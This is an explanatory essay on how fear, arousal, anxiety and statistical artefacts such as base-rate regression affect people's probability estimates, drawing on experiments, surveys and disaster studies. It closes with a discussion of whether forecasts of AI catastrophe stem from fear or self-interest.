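Under the stake-likelihood hypothesis, having something at stake causes arousal, which people misread as high likelihood, whether the outcome is good or bad. A fan should be just as excited when asked how likely her team is to lose as when asked how likely it is to win, so she should overestimate both chances, whereas wishful thinking would lead her to overestimate only the chance of winning.

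Suppose the spectator gives each team a 50% chance of winning. A fan with a desirability bias might give her team a 55% chance of winning and a 45% chance of losing, and a fan with a pessimistic bias might do the reverse. If the stake-likelihood hypothesis is right, a fan might answer 55% whether she is asked about her team's chance of winning or its chance of losing, even though the two can't both be 55%.

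If arousal raised people's estimates, that would affect how to interpret the card-game experiments. Many of them compare people who would win something by drawing a marked card with people who would lose something. If excitement raised both groups' estimates by five points, the estimates would still match, and a researcher would conclude that having a stake made no difference. Detecting the increase would require a comparison group with nothing at stake.

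Vosgerau tested the hypothesis in four studies. In the first, arousal raised people's judgments of likelihood. In the second, the judgments rose because people misread the arousal that came from having a stake in the outcome. In the third, this happened with both desirable and undesirable events. In the fourth, conducted outside the laboratory, soccer fans' judgments also showed both optimism and pessimism. Vosgerau concluded that wishful thinking might be less common than psychologists had believed, and that pessimism might be as common as optimism.

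### The failed replications

In 2016, de Molière and Harris published a series of studies that tried to reproduce these results, some by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible and others by testing the same idea in a different way. According to FORRT, they failed to find the effect, and their Bayesian meta-analysis of the combined evidence supported the conclusion that there is no effect.

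A study can fail to find an effect just because it had too few participants. A Bayesian analysis instead compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect. If people with a stake and people without one give nearly identical estimates in study after study, the data fit "no effect" better than they fit a difference of several points. So the meta-analysis is evidence against the hypothesis, not just a lack of evidence for it.

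Harris and colleagues, who include both replicators, describe the failure as one to reproduce Vosgerau's results with positive outcomes. They still think people overestimate the probability of negative events relative to neutral ones, and they found this themselves when they adapted Vosgerau's dice game. The severity effect therefore survives, but arousal is not a convincing explanation for it, because arousal should have made a prize seem more likely as well as a loss.

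A defender of the hypothesis could reply that losses are more arousing than gains of the same size. That could be true, but someone would have to measure people's arousal and show that it predicts their estimates.

Attention is a simpler explanation than arousal for some of the results with good outcomes. In *Predicting World Cup results* (2008), people seemed to think a soccer team was more likely to win if its victory would earn them money. But in a follow-up, the researchers made one team stand out without promising anyone money, and people rated that team's chances higher too. The researchers concluded that attention alone may explain the first result. A fan pays more attention to her own team, so she might overestimate its chances even if her heart rate didn't change.

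Misattribution has failed to replicate in at least one other setting. Inzlicht and Al-Khindi had reported that it affected a brain signal that follows people's mistakes. *Error-Related Negativity and the Misattribution of State-Anxiety Following Errors* did not reproduce this, although it suggests that a different design might. The failed replication doesn't bear directly on probability, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the coffee experiment until someone repeats it with more people.

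### Waiting for an electric shock

In the most careful experiments on this question, fear lowered the probabilities people gave. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports these five experiments, which involved 1,714 people. Some faced electric shocks, and the others faced losing money.

In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam sat at a screen with one wrist connected to a device that gave electric shocks. The researchers adjusted the shock's strength for each person until it was clearly painful. A striped patch then appeared for 150 milliseconds, tilted slightly to the left or right, and the participant had to say which way.

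Before each block of trials, participants learned which tilt was dangerous. When a dangerous patch appeared, they had a one-in-three chance of getting a shock within the next eight seconds, while safe patches were never followed by a shock. Their answers didn't affect the shocks, but correct answers could earn them money, so it made sense to report what they saw.

The researchers regularly switched which tilt was dangerous, so if someone found left-tilting patches easier to see, the effect would cancel out. They measured wishful thinking by subtracting people's accuracy on dangerous patches from their accuracy on safe ones. Someone who always said "safe" would score 100, and someone who always said "dangerous" would score −100.

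People identified 72.3% of the safe patches correctly but only 68.6% of the dangerous ones. The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 new people and found the effect again.

The next three experiments took place online and used money instead of shocks. In the first, participants started with up to £25 and watched an animated bag of money explode whenever they lost some of it. The second showed eight patches in a row and asked which way they leaned overall, and the third showed 100 dots and asked whether more were red or blue. The gap between safe and dangerous patterns was about 17 percentage points in the first of these, four in the second and eight in the third.

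Averaged over everyone in the four experiments, people were right about 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of dangerous ones. This gap of 8.3 points exaggerates how far their view of the danger was off. If half the patterns were dangerous, as in the shock experiment, people correctly reported danger for 69.8% of the dangerous half and wrongly reported it for 21.9% of the safe half. Overall, they reported danger in

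(69.8% + 21.9%) ÷ 2 ≈ 46%

of cases, when the true figure was 50%. So people reported danger about four points too rarely. The poisoned apples and falling containers had raised estimates by a similar amount.

### Whether people believed they were safe

A participant who says "safe" could be making a hopeful guess, like the students who predicted that their own basketball team would win. The shock experiment partly ruled this out, because participants also rated their confidence in each answer, and the researchers paid them in a way that made honest ratings the most profitable.

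Confidence changed in the same direction as the answers. On average, participants gave a 48.6% chance that they had just seen a dangerous patch, reliably below the true rate of 50%, so their beliefs do seem to have shifted slightly. The later experiments had larger effects but didn't measure confidence, so some of the difference there could come from hopeful guessing rather than changed beliefs.

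Fear doesn't seem to have made people worse at the task in general. If it had merely distracted them, their accuracy should have dropped for both safe and dangerous patterns, since they didn't know which kind was coming. But when participants knew they couldn't lose anything, their accuracy was between their accuracy on safe patterns and on dangerous ones.

Participants may also have said "safe" because they felt that saying it would keep them safe. After the three online experiments that used these tasks, 81% of participants correctly answered that only the pattern decided whether they could lose money. Their average gap was 8.3 points, close to the 9.7 points for those who gave another answer.

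### When fear can bend a judgment

The effect was larger when the pattern was harder to read. With the shocks, the gap was about eight points for the hardest patches and about two and a half points for the easy and medium ones, where it wasn't statistically significant. In the other three experiments, the gap was also larger for harder patterns. When a patch is obviously tilted to the left, it's difficult for people to persuade themselves that it isn't.

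Engelmann and colleagues had expected people to trade comfort against accuracy. In their model, a person chooses how far to bend a belief, and the gap between their beliefs about safe and dangerous patterns is

W = 2σqZ ÷ (M + 2λ).

Here σ is how much the person suffers from waiting for something bad, q is the chance of a shock after a dangerous pattern, and Z is how bad the shock would be. M is the prize for accuracy. λ is how hard it is to fool oneself, which increases as the evidence gets clearer. Wishful thinking should therefore grow as the harm gets worse, and shrink as the evidence gets clearer or the prize for accuracy gets larger.

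Only the prediction about the evidence clearly came true. Raising the prize for accuracy by as much as 200 times, from 5p to £10, didn't shrink the overall gap in any of the experiments. People took longer to answer when the prize was larger and said they had concentrated harder, so they did notice it.

The size of the harm also mattered little. In the first online experiment, participants felt more anxious about losing £5 at a time (4.15 on a scale from 1 to 5) than about losing 10p (3.39). But the larger loss increased the gap by less than three points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This makes it hard to say that more dread produces more denial, and the possibility of a loss of either size seems to have been enough to produce it.

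A larger prize did reduce wishful thinking in some people who could get better evidence. In the dot experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds to answer and could count the dots. Just over half never counted, and they took about three seconds to answer. Those who sometimes counted showed less wishful thinking when the prize was larger. The few who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no clear wishful thinking at either prize level.

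In response, the researchers suggest that people may be able to fool themselves freely up to a limit set by the evidence, but not beyond it. A larger prize can't stop people from fooling themselves within that limit, but it can make them examine the evidence more carefully, which lowers the limit.

### Losing money and failing to gain it

The fifth experiment tested whether the fear of losing was responsible. Half of the 600 participants started with £16 and lost 50p each time a certain pattern appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained 50p each time a certain pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to end up with £8, so only the description differed.

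People who could lose money were about 14 points more accurate on safe patterns than on dangerous ones, as before. Those who could gain money were about five points less accurate when the pattern would pay them than when it would not. They were slightly pessimistic about their gains, although they reported more excitement than the first group. This also conflicts with the stake-likelihood hypothesis, which predicts that excitement makes gains seem more likely.

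The pessimism may have been a kind of insurance. A participant who answers "no gain" wins the accuracy prize if there is no gain, which makes up for part of the disappointment. The pessimism was small and no longer significant among people who said they liked taking risks, which supports this explanation. But people who could lose money could have insured themselves in the same way, and they didn't seem to.

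People also differed widely. In an earlier version of the paper, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2019) report that 63% of participants in the shock experiment were less accurate on dangerous patches. The rest were equally accurate on both kinds of patch or more accurate on dangerous ones. In the online experiments, people's scores on half of the trials predicted their scores on the other half fairly well, so at least some people seem to have a stable tendency toward optimism or pessimism.

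### Sad stories and frightened people

Other research suggests that fear makes bad things seem more likely. In the classic experiment, Johnson and Tversky (1983) had people read a short newspaper report of a tragic death and then estimate how often various misfortunes happen. Readers gave higher estimates for all of them. Surprisingly, the increase was no larger for the cause of death in the report, or for similar causes, than for unrelated ones. A happy story lowered the estimates by a comparable amount.

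This looks like the effect of a mood, because the stories gave people no useful evidence about most of the risks they were judging. But bad moods such as sadness, anger and fear don't all have the same effect. Lerner and Keltner found in 2001 that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk while angry people gave optimistic ones, whether they were generally fearful or angry or the researchers had induced the emotion.

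Lerner and Keltner's explanation is that people feel uncertain and not in control when they are afraid, but certain and in control when they are angry. Their result is also evidence against arousal as the cause, because anger can make the heart pound as much as fear does.

Wake, Wormwood and Satpute pooled later studies of fear in a 2020 meta-analysis and found that fear was associated with higher estimates of risk and less risk-taking. The effect was small to moderate on average, but varied widely between studies. The analysis combined experiments that made people afraid with studies of people who were already afraid, so the average doesn't measure only the effect of fear.

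### Anxious people and everyday misfortunes

Researchers who study anxiety and depression use the term "probability bias" for the tendency to rate bad events as relatively likely and good events as relatively unlikely. Booth, Aydın and colleagues (2026) report in *Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure* that they routinely find correlations between this tendency and the severity of symptoms, of at least .30 for anxiety and at least .40 for depression.

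A correlation of .30 is noticeable but modest. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of people in the more anxious half would also be in the more pessimistic half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Booth and colleagues add that the link with anxiety seems to be indirect, so it may depend on something else that tends to accompany anxiety.

Their questionnaire lists 12 good events and 12 bad ones. People rate each on a seven-point scale from "Would never happen to me" to "Would definitely happen to me", and their bias score is the difference between their ratings of the bad and good events. In a first study with 228 Turkish students, this score correlated .44 with anxiety and .66 with depression.

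Those two figures are probably too high. The researchers chose the final 24 events from 127 partly because answers to them were clearly related to symptoms and mood, then calculated the correlations from the same students' answers. Some events will have been related to symptoms in that group by chance, and choosing them inflates the correlations. The lower figures of .30 and .40 are safer estimates.

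On the seven-step scale, students rated the good events likelier on average (about 4.7) than the bad ones (about 4.2), so many of the more anxious students may have been less hopeful than their classmates without expecting the worst. Nobody checked what later happened to the students, so we can't tell from the study whether the anxious or the calm ones were more accurate. Many of the bad events were social misfortunes and embarrassments, which may really happen more often to people who are anxious around others.

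Booth and colleagues also deliberately left numbers out of the scale. They cite evidence that the bias weakens when people must give a figure such as 75%, perhaps because numbers make people think more analytically. A questionnaire about what "might" or "would probably" happen may therefore overstate how much anxiety affects a numerical forecast.

### Fear of flying

People with a specific fear allow a closer test, because researchers can ask them about the thing they dread. *Evaluating Perceived Probability of Threat-Relevant Outcomes and Temporal Orientation in Flying Phobia* (Mavromoustakos, Clark and Rock, 2016) compared 60 people who were very afraid of flying with 55 who had little or no such fear. Participants imagined being in various situations and gave the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the event described would really happen. In one situation, a plane collides with another five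 minutes after take-off.

The frightened flyers gave higher probabilities for air disasters, as expected, but also for misfortunes that had nothing to do with planes, such as lightning setting their house on fire. The researchers had predicted no difference for the unrelated misfortunes, because an earlier study of people with claustrophobia had found a difference only for events related to their phobia. Perhaps the frightened flyers were more anxious in general.

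Ignorance about air travel doesn't seem to be the reason. Mavromoustakos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people with and without a fear of flying gave similar estimates of figures such as the number of deaths in airline accidents. Someone can apparently know roughly how rare crashes are and still feel that their own plane is likely to crash. Similarly, Butler and Mathews found that people with generalised anxiety disorder gave higher probabilities than others for bad events happening to themselves, but not for bad events happening to someone else.

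Imagination may be part of the explanation. In an experiment by Sherman and colleagues, people who imagined catching a disease with easily pictured symptoms thought they were more likely to get it than did people who imagined one with hard-to-picture symptoms. Someone who dreads flying has probably imagined a crash many times. In the questionnaire, they had to imagine one again just before giving a probability, which could have made the difference between the groups larger than it is in daily life.

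The correlation between anxiety and high estimates may also arise partly because high estimates cause fear. Cognitive-behavioural theories of anxiety hold that overestimating a danger contributes to fear of it. Booth and colleagues cite studies in which pessimistic expectations predicted later depressive symptoms, and others in which a fall in probability bias helped explain patients' improvement during treatment for anxiety.

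### After a disaster

Disasters frighten many people at once, whatever their temperament. A week after the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, when the radioactive cloud had reached Poland, Dolinski and colleagues asked Polish students how likely they were to get radiation sickness. The students thought they were more vulnerable than other people. Izydorczak, Antoniuk and colleagues (2022) describe this study in *Temporal aspects of unrealistic optimism and robustness of this bias* and call the pattern unrealistic pessimism.

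A radioactive cloud is a good reason to worry, but it threatens everyone underneath it, so most of the students can't have been at greater risk than the people around them. The statistical distortions that Harris and colleagues describe are also unlikely to explain the result, since they usually make people look too optimistic about rare misfortunes.

The pessimism may have been useful. The pessimistic students took more precautions, such as staying indoors and drinking an iodine solution. Fear might have made them careful, or taking precautions might have kept the danger on their minds.

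Burger and Palmer found similar pessimism after the 1989 earthquake in California. When they asked again three months later, people had gone back to thinking they were safer than others. Izydorczak and colleagues suggest that pessimism may be too stressful to keep up for long.

Helweg-Larsen surveyed students in Los Angeles a week after a later California earthquake, the Northridge earthquake of 1994, and repeatedly over the next five months. Throughout, they were neither optimistic nor pessimistic about their own risk from earthquakes, but they were optimistic about other disasters, such as floods. Burger and Palmer had asked about natural disasters in general, so the optimism they found after three months may not have extended to earthquakes.

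Izydorczak and colleagues found little unrealistic pessimism during the coronavirus pandemic in the one group they followed, 120 employees of a company in Poland. Sixteen times in a year, the employees rated how likely they and an average person of their age and gender were to catch the virus, on a scale from 1 to 11. They rated their own risk at 4.8 on average and the other person's at 6.2.

In April and May 2020, when they thought the risk was highest, they no longer saw themselves as clearly safer than others. But they never became pessimistic as a group, and their optimism grew when the government tightened its restrictions. This rise in optimism may have been a comforting response to a threatening signal, as in the shock experiment. It may also have occurred because people stuck at home were less exposed, or thought they were.

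These disaster studies all compare people's estimates of their own risk with their estimates of other people's, so someone can count as optimistic and still greatly overestimate the danger. For example, an employee who put their own chance of infection at 40% and everyone else's at 60% would count as an optimist even if both chances were really 10%.

### Why the results conflict

In the shock experiment, people could feel better straight away by deciding that the patch was safe. But Johnson and Tversky's readers were in a bad mood because of a tragedy in a newspaper report, and a low estimate of the number of deaths from some other cause wouldn't have undone that tragedy. So fear about one thing may raise people's estimates of other dangers, while people facing a particular danger have a motive to deny it.

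This can't be the whole explanation, because people who are afraid of flying would also feel better if they believed planes were safe. But their fear has lasted much longer. A participant in the shock experiment saw a patch for a fraction of a second and had no memories or news reports to consult. Someone with a phobia may have spent years remembering bad flights and imagining worse ones, which can feel like evidence. Denial is also harder to keep up for years than for eight seconds.

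The two kinds of research also study different people. Engelmann and colleagues point out that their recruitment message for the first experiment mentioned electric shocks, so people terrified of shocks probably didn't volunteer. A study of phobias instead seeks out the people with the strongest fears.

In the online experiments, people who felt more anxious about losing money showed slightly more wishful thinking, although the link was only borderline significant. A general measure of anxious symptoms was not clearly related to wishful thinking. This differs from what Booth and colleagues found with a questionnaire, and it suggests that being nervous about a particular loss and being an anxious person may affect judgments differently.

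The experiments are better evidence about cause and effect than the correlations, because the researchers decided which pattern was dangerous. But the experiments show only what happens when someone briefly faces a mild shock or a small loss, while the correlations concern fears that people live with.

The experiments also differ in whether people could act on the danger, and nobody seems to have tested the effect of this properly. Participants who thought a patch was dangerous could do nothing about it, so a false alarm wouldn't have protected them. In the orchard experiment, people gave higher estimates only when the farmer could still build a fence. Engelmann and colleagues propose letting participants pay to avert the harm, to test whether this reduces wishful thinking. If they are right about comfort and Harris and colleagues are right about the unequal consequences of errors, the same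 frightened person could underestimate a danger when they can't escape it and overestimate it when they can.

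## Do people overestimate rare disasters, and is fear the reason?

Psychologists invented most of the dangers in the experiments above, but in surveys about real dangers, researchers can compare people's answers with how often the event happens. People often overestimate rare disasters, sometimes enormously. But they also seem to overestimate rare events that nobody fears, so a high estimate is weak evidence that fear caused it.

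### Teenagers who expect to die

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked 3,436 teenagers aged 14 to 18, along with 256 local seventh and ninth graders, to estimate their chance of dying in the next year. The actual rate is about 0.08%, but the most common answers were 5% and 10%, according to Mind Hacks' *Teenagers* (2010). At a rate of 5%, a school with 1,000 pupils would lose about 50 of them every year, compared with fewer than one at the actual rate.

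Other surveys have found similar pessimism about the longer term. Borowsky, Ireland and Resnick (2009) report in *Health status and behavioral outcomes for youth* that 14.7% of 20,594 American adolescents thought they had at least a 50% chance of dying before 35. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many youth expect to die early, new APPC study finds*, 6.7% of 4,201 people aged 14 to 22 expected to die before 30.

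Fear may not explain this, since most teenagers don't seem to dwell on death. When Gallup asked them how often they thought about their own death, 32% said "not at all" and 36% said "hardly at all."

*Can Adolescents Predict Significant Life Events?* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2007) compared teenagers' estimates of the chances of various life events with what they reported in later rounds of a national survey. On average, their estimates were close to the actual rates or too optimistic, except for dying, where they were too pessimistic.

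Death is presumably also the event teenagers dread most, so fear could explain the exception. But death is much rarer than most things that happen to teenagers. Millstein and Halpern-Felsher (2001), in *Perceptions of Risk and Vulnerability*, give a yearly chance of just under 6% for a teenage girl becoming pregnant and just under 10% for a teenager becoming the victim of a violent crime. To separate dread from rarity, researchers would need an event that is as rare as a teenager's death but not frightening.

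The estimates do contain some information. Add Health's *Adolescents survival expectations and premature mortality* describes a follow-up of 18,923 people from the same national study that Borowsky and colleagues used. Those who, as adolescents, had put their chance of reaching 35 at 50% or less were more likely to have died by the end of 2021 than more confident people of the same sex and race. Some of them probably had good reasons to worry, even if a 50% chance of dying before 35 was far too high an estimate.

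In Fischhoff's survey, teenagers who expected to experience more crime also gave themselves a higher chance of dying. Having already experienced violence or health problems made little or no difference. These teenagers may have seen the world as a dangerous place, or they may just have given high numbers whenever asked about something bad.

Adults make similar mistakes. *Older Adults Vastly Overestimate Both HIV Acquisition Risk and HIV Prevalence* reports that participants in rural South Africa greatly overestimated their own chance of catching HIV and how many people already had it. Very few underestimated how common it was.

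The researchers wondered whether the high estimates had made people fatalistic, so that they saw no point in being careful. But people who overestimated their own risk didn't differ significantly in their sexual behaviour from those who judged it accurately. Perhaps they didn't fully believe their estimates, or fatalism made some people careless while fear made others careful.

### How an average rises without fear

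Suppose a misfortune has a 1% chance of happening to each of ten people. Nine of them say 1%, and the tenth, who has no idea, says 50%. Their average estimate is

(9 × 1% + 50%) ÷ 10 = 5.9%.

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and nine people say so while a tenth says 50%. Their average is 5.9%, so the group seems to exaggerate the danger nearly sixfold, although nobody is afraid and the median answer is still 1%. This is base-rate regression. Mistakes about rare events don't cancel out, because someone can overestimate a 1% chance by up to 99 percentage points but underestimate it by only one. If the true chance were 99%, and nine people said so while the tenth still said 50%, the average would be 94.1%, which is too low.

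Real surveys do include people like the tenth person. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found suspiciously many answers of exactly 50% in surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. These extra answers disappeared when people chose from a scale with explicit options instead of giving their own number. Apparently, some people who answer 50% mean "fifty-fifty" in the sense of "I don't know". In *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) warn that this creates problems for anyone who uses such answers to make decisions.

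Fischhoff's teenagers also answered "50%" more often than expected. Some of the adolescents who said they had an even chance of dying before 35 may likewise have meant that they couldn't tell.

A few confused people can't explain all of the teenagers' pessimism, though, because the most common answers were 5% and 10%. Many teenagers probably had no sense of a number as small as 0.08%. Someone who thinks in whole percentages can't give an answer between 0 and 1%, and 1% is about 12 times the true figure.

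According to *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), Zhang and Maloney showed that when people estimate frequencies from memory or by eye, they systematically overestimate small ones and underestimate large ones. This distortion is easiest to describe using the logarithm of the odds.

For example, suppose the pull halves the logarithm of the odds, which is the same as taking their square root. A teenager's chance of dying within a year is 0.08%, or odds of 1 to 1,249. The square root of 1,249 is about 35, so the teenager would estimate the odds at 1 to 35, a chance of about 2.8%. The strength of the pull varies, but an ordinary distortion like this could turn 0.08% into a few percent, whether the outcome is dying or winning a scholarship.

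The same distortion may explain why people in the orchard experiment overestimated a small share of bad apples even when those apples were only sour.

### Rare good luck

Researchers can separate fear from noise by also asking about good events that are just as rare. Suppose people estimate a 1% chance of a serious illness at 8% and a 1% chance of a large prize at 6%. Their estimate for the illness is seven points too high, but the estimate for the prize is five points too high as well. Fear would then be a plausible explanation for only the remaining two points. (As before, a neutral event would make an even better comparison.)

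In one of their 2017 studies, Harris and colleagues gave 102 female students at Cardiff University a list of 40 events of both kinds and asked how many out of 100 women in their year would experience each one.

On average, the students guessed that about seven in 100 would become known nationwide in their profession, four would marry a millionaire and one would marry a film star. If that last guess were right, about 100 of the women at a university with 10,000 female students would marry film stars. Nobody checked what happened to these women, but the guesses are surely too high.

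The students also guessed that about 13 in 100 would get lung cancer, roughly twice the British rate of 6 in 100. Fear of cancer might explain that guess, but fear can't explain their guess about film stars, since they rated marrying one as close to neutral and, if anything, slightly undesirable.

The true rates of the good and bad events didn't match, so this study can't show that fear adds nothing to estimates of lung cancer. It does show why researchers shouldn't assume that fear causes the whole error.

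### Looking gloomy and hopeful at once

Someone who overestimates a danger can still count as an optimist in a study that asks people to compare their own risk with other people's. One reason is the response scale, which runs from −3 to +3. Even people who knew exactly who would get lung cancer would average −0.76 on it, which would count as optimism.

Harris and colleagues point out that sampling can make this worse. A sample of 100 people should include six who will get lung cancer, but if it includes only five, as it easily may, the average falls to −0.80. Samples, especially small ones, are more likely to contain too few members of a rare group than too many.

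If this explains the apparent optimism, people should seem pessimistic about rare good events, because most people won't experience those either. Genuine optimists should instead expect these events to be more likely for themselves than for other people. To test this, the researchers had the Cardiff students rate their own chances against those of the average female student in their year, on a scale from −5 to +5, where negative numbers mean "less likely than average".

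| Event | Guess for how many in 100 would experience it | Own chance compared with average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Own their own home | 72 | +1.28 |
| Starting salary over £20,000 | 53 | +0.40 |
| Injured in a road accident | 27 | +0.41 |
| Starting salary over £30,000 | 26 | −0.84 |
| Starting salary over £40,000 | 13 | −1.38 |
| Lung cancer | 13 | −1.21 |
| Marry a millionaire | 4 | −1.52 |
| Contract AIDS | 3 | −1.75 |

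The students looked optimistic about a salary over £20,000 but pessimistic about one over £40,000, although they presumably wanted the higher salary more. Across all the events, they thought both good and bad ones were less likely to happen to them than to the average student. An event's perceived frequency accounted for 58% of the differences between events, and its desirability had no clear effect of its own.

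Base-rate regression can also make people look comparatively optimistic. Suppose 6% of people will get a disease, but everyone thinks the figure is 15%. Each person also has some evidence about their own risk, such as a medical test that comes out positive for 80% of those who will get the disease and 20% of those who won't.

Starting from 15%, Bayes' rule implies that someone with a positive test should estimate their chance at about 41%, and someone with a negative test at about 4%. Since the disease is rarer than people think, only 23.6% of them test positive. The average estimate of their own risk is therefore

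0.236 × 41.4% + 0.764 × 4.2% ≈ 13%.

People estimate their own risk at 13% on average, more than twice the true rate of 6%. A researcher might still call them optimists, because they put the average person's risk at 15%. Their only mistake is starting from the wrong base rate, and neither hope nor fear causes it.

### One in thirty million

Researchers can't check estimates of the chance of human extinction against past frequencies, but they can check whether people give consistent answers. The Forecasting Research Institute did this alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated risks to humanity.

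Ezra Karger, a research director at the institute, describes the results in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute first asked several hundred members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

Next, the researchers showed the same group about ten events with known probabilities, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to estimate the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X". This time the median was one in 15 million for extinction from any cause and one in 30 million for AI. The estimate for AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000, although nobody had told them anything new about AI.

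The researchers changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so it isn't clear which made the difference. People tend to hear odds like "one in a million" in talk about lotteries and lightning, so the format alone might make them think of smaller chances. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the least likely examples from the list, and several people then chose the least likely of those that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. If so, one in 30 million reflects their real belief no better than 2% does.

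Examples can also raise an estimate. Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that someone in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed lower than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to one in 70,000, much closer to the right answer of about one in 50,000. This is one person's guess about one question, and Karger says it isn't yet clear whether examples make people more accurate on average.

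The "1 in X" format can also mislead people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that they may think 1 in 700 is a greater chance than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. Someone who makes this mistake could fill in a larger X to express a greater danger. For chances below 1%, the paper suggests giving frequencies out of a fixed number of people, which avoids both this problem and awkward decimals.

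Karger also recalls an interview in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, then suggested about 15%. Someone who saw only the number might think she was frightened.

The public's estimate for AI fell by less than two percentage points, a smaller difference than poison made to the estimates in the orchard. But for very unlikely events, a little noise, a change of format or a little fear could each account for almost all of someone's estimate. When Karger gave the interview, the institute hadn't yet tried the same comparison with experts or experienced forecasters.

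### Hopeful about oneself, gloomy about the country

People often expect their own lives to go well but their country to do badly. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* quotes the psychologist Tali Sharot, who calls this "private optimism" and "public despair". These people may seem to be either fooling themselves about their own lives or too frightened about everyone else's.

But both expectations can be right. Suppose the share of people who are victims of a serious crime each year rises from 2% to 4%. Everyone can then correctly say that the country is becoming more dangerous, while most people can still correctly expect to be safe.

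People also know their own lives from experience, including all the days when nothing bad happened. They know their country largely from the news, which reports a plane crash but not the thousands of planes that landed safely. If they judge how common disasters are by how many they can remember, they will probably overestimate them. A Gallup article suggests this is why teenagers misjudge their chances of dying in different ways, since events like the attack on the World Trade Center are hard to forget.

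Control may matter too. A worker worried about a recession can't do much about the recession itself, but can look for a safer job or save money, so they could reasonably expect to do better than the country as a whole, at least if other people are less careful.

News coverage doesn't rule out fear completely, because people may remember a plane crash partly because it frightened them.

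## Who says that AI catastrophe forecasts come from fear or from wishes?

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and warned in a post that it and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives." The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

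Hubinger's figure is an AI catastrophe forecast, a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. People often call this probability p(doom), and critics call those who give high numbers "doomers". Some critics think fear inflates these forecasts, and others think the forecasters benefit from making them. People who take the danger seriously explain low forecasts similarly.

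### An old habit of expecting the end

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by CSIS, the Washington think tank where he worked, James Lewis calls the threat of extinction from AI nonsense and asks why people believe in it. He sees the belief as the latest in a series of panics, like the one in 1964, when a magazine announced that the world had entered an age of famine. In his view, people learned from nuclear weapons to expect technology to destroy them, and films such as *Dr. Strangelove* sustained that expectation. Events like the 2008 financial crisis then made people doubt that democracies can manage change. He adds that scary stories attract larger audiences than happy ones.

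Lewis decides that the forecasts are false before he explains them, so his explanation can't be evidence that they're false. Past panics that proved unfounded might count as evidence. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* connects AI doomers with a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions that the end of the world was near. But such a list can only contain failed predictions, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. It does show that people often predict the end of the world on poor evidence, which is a good reason to ask AI forecasters for theirs.

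Other critics compare the forecasts with religion. In *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying*, Johnson (2026) argues that they express a faith in technology disguised as fear of it, since prophets of destruction also promise salvation. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* argues that AI predictions deserve less trust than climate scientists' predictions because they resemble Christian predictions of the apocalypse, although it accepts that AI is a risk.

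In *The Adolescence of Technology*, even Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warns against "doomerism", which to him partly means thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. But he also says it would be absurd to shrug off the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei is attacking people who speak plainly to make himself look sensible and moderate.

The comparison also oversimplifies the history. Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, writes that for nearly all of Western history, virtually everyone believed humanity was indestructible. Christians who expected the Last Judgment still expected people to exist after it. So a fear of extinction can't just be an old habit, though a habit of expecting upheaval might make extinction easier to believe.

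Some evidence links expecting the end of the world with seeing more danger. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a survey in which nearly a third of 1,409 Americans said the world would end in their lifetime. People who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it also saw greater risk from global threats, including technological ones. But this is a correlation, and worrying about real threats could lead someone to think the end is near. Matthew Billet, who led the research, doesn't claim that it shows whether any particular prediction is accurate.

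A simpler version of the charge is that people dislike change. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the claim that the whole field is a case of "luddite cognitive bias". In *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts speakers' arguments about AI risk, two speakers say that fiction and culture have taught the public to fear AI, and one blames male status anxiety. *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* compares some doomers to people with anxiety disorders and proposes a feedback loop in which the threat seems more real the more they think about it.

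But dislike of new technology is an odd explanation for catastrophe forecasts from people who build it. Religion News Service quotes a book by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, both critics of AI hype, who write that nearly all doomers think AI development is a net good. Many of them have built their careers on it.

### What a forecaster might gain

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has led AI teams at Google and Baidu, thinks alarm about AI is profitable. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch, he says that companies have used alarm to push for rules that burden their competitors, and that some entrepreneurs have used it to interest investors, on the reasoning that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. A company can also present its own product as the safe one.

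Ng has seen people start with mild warnings, get attention or praise for them, and become more alarmist over time. He thinks some of them eventually feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said earlier.

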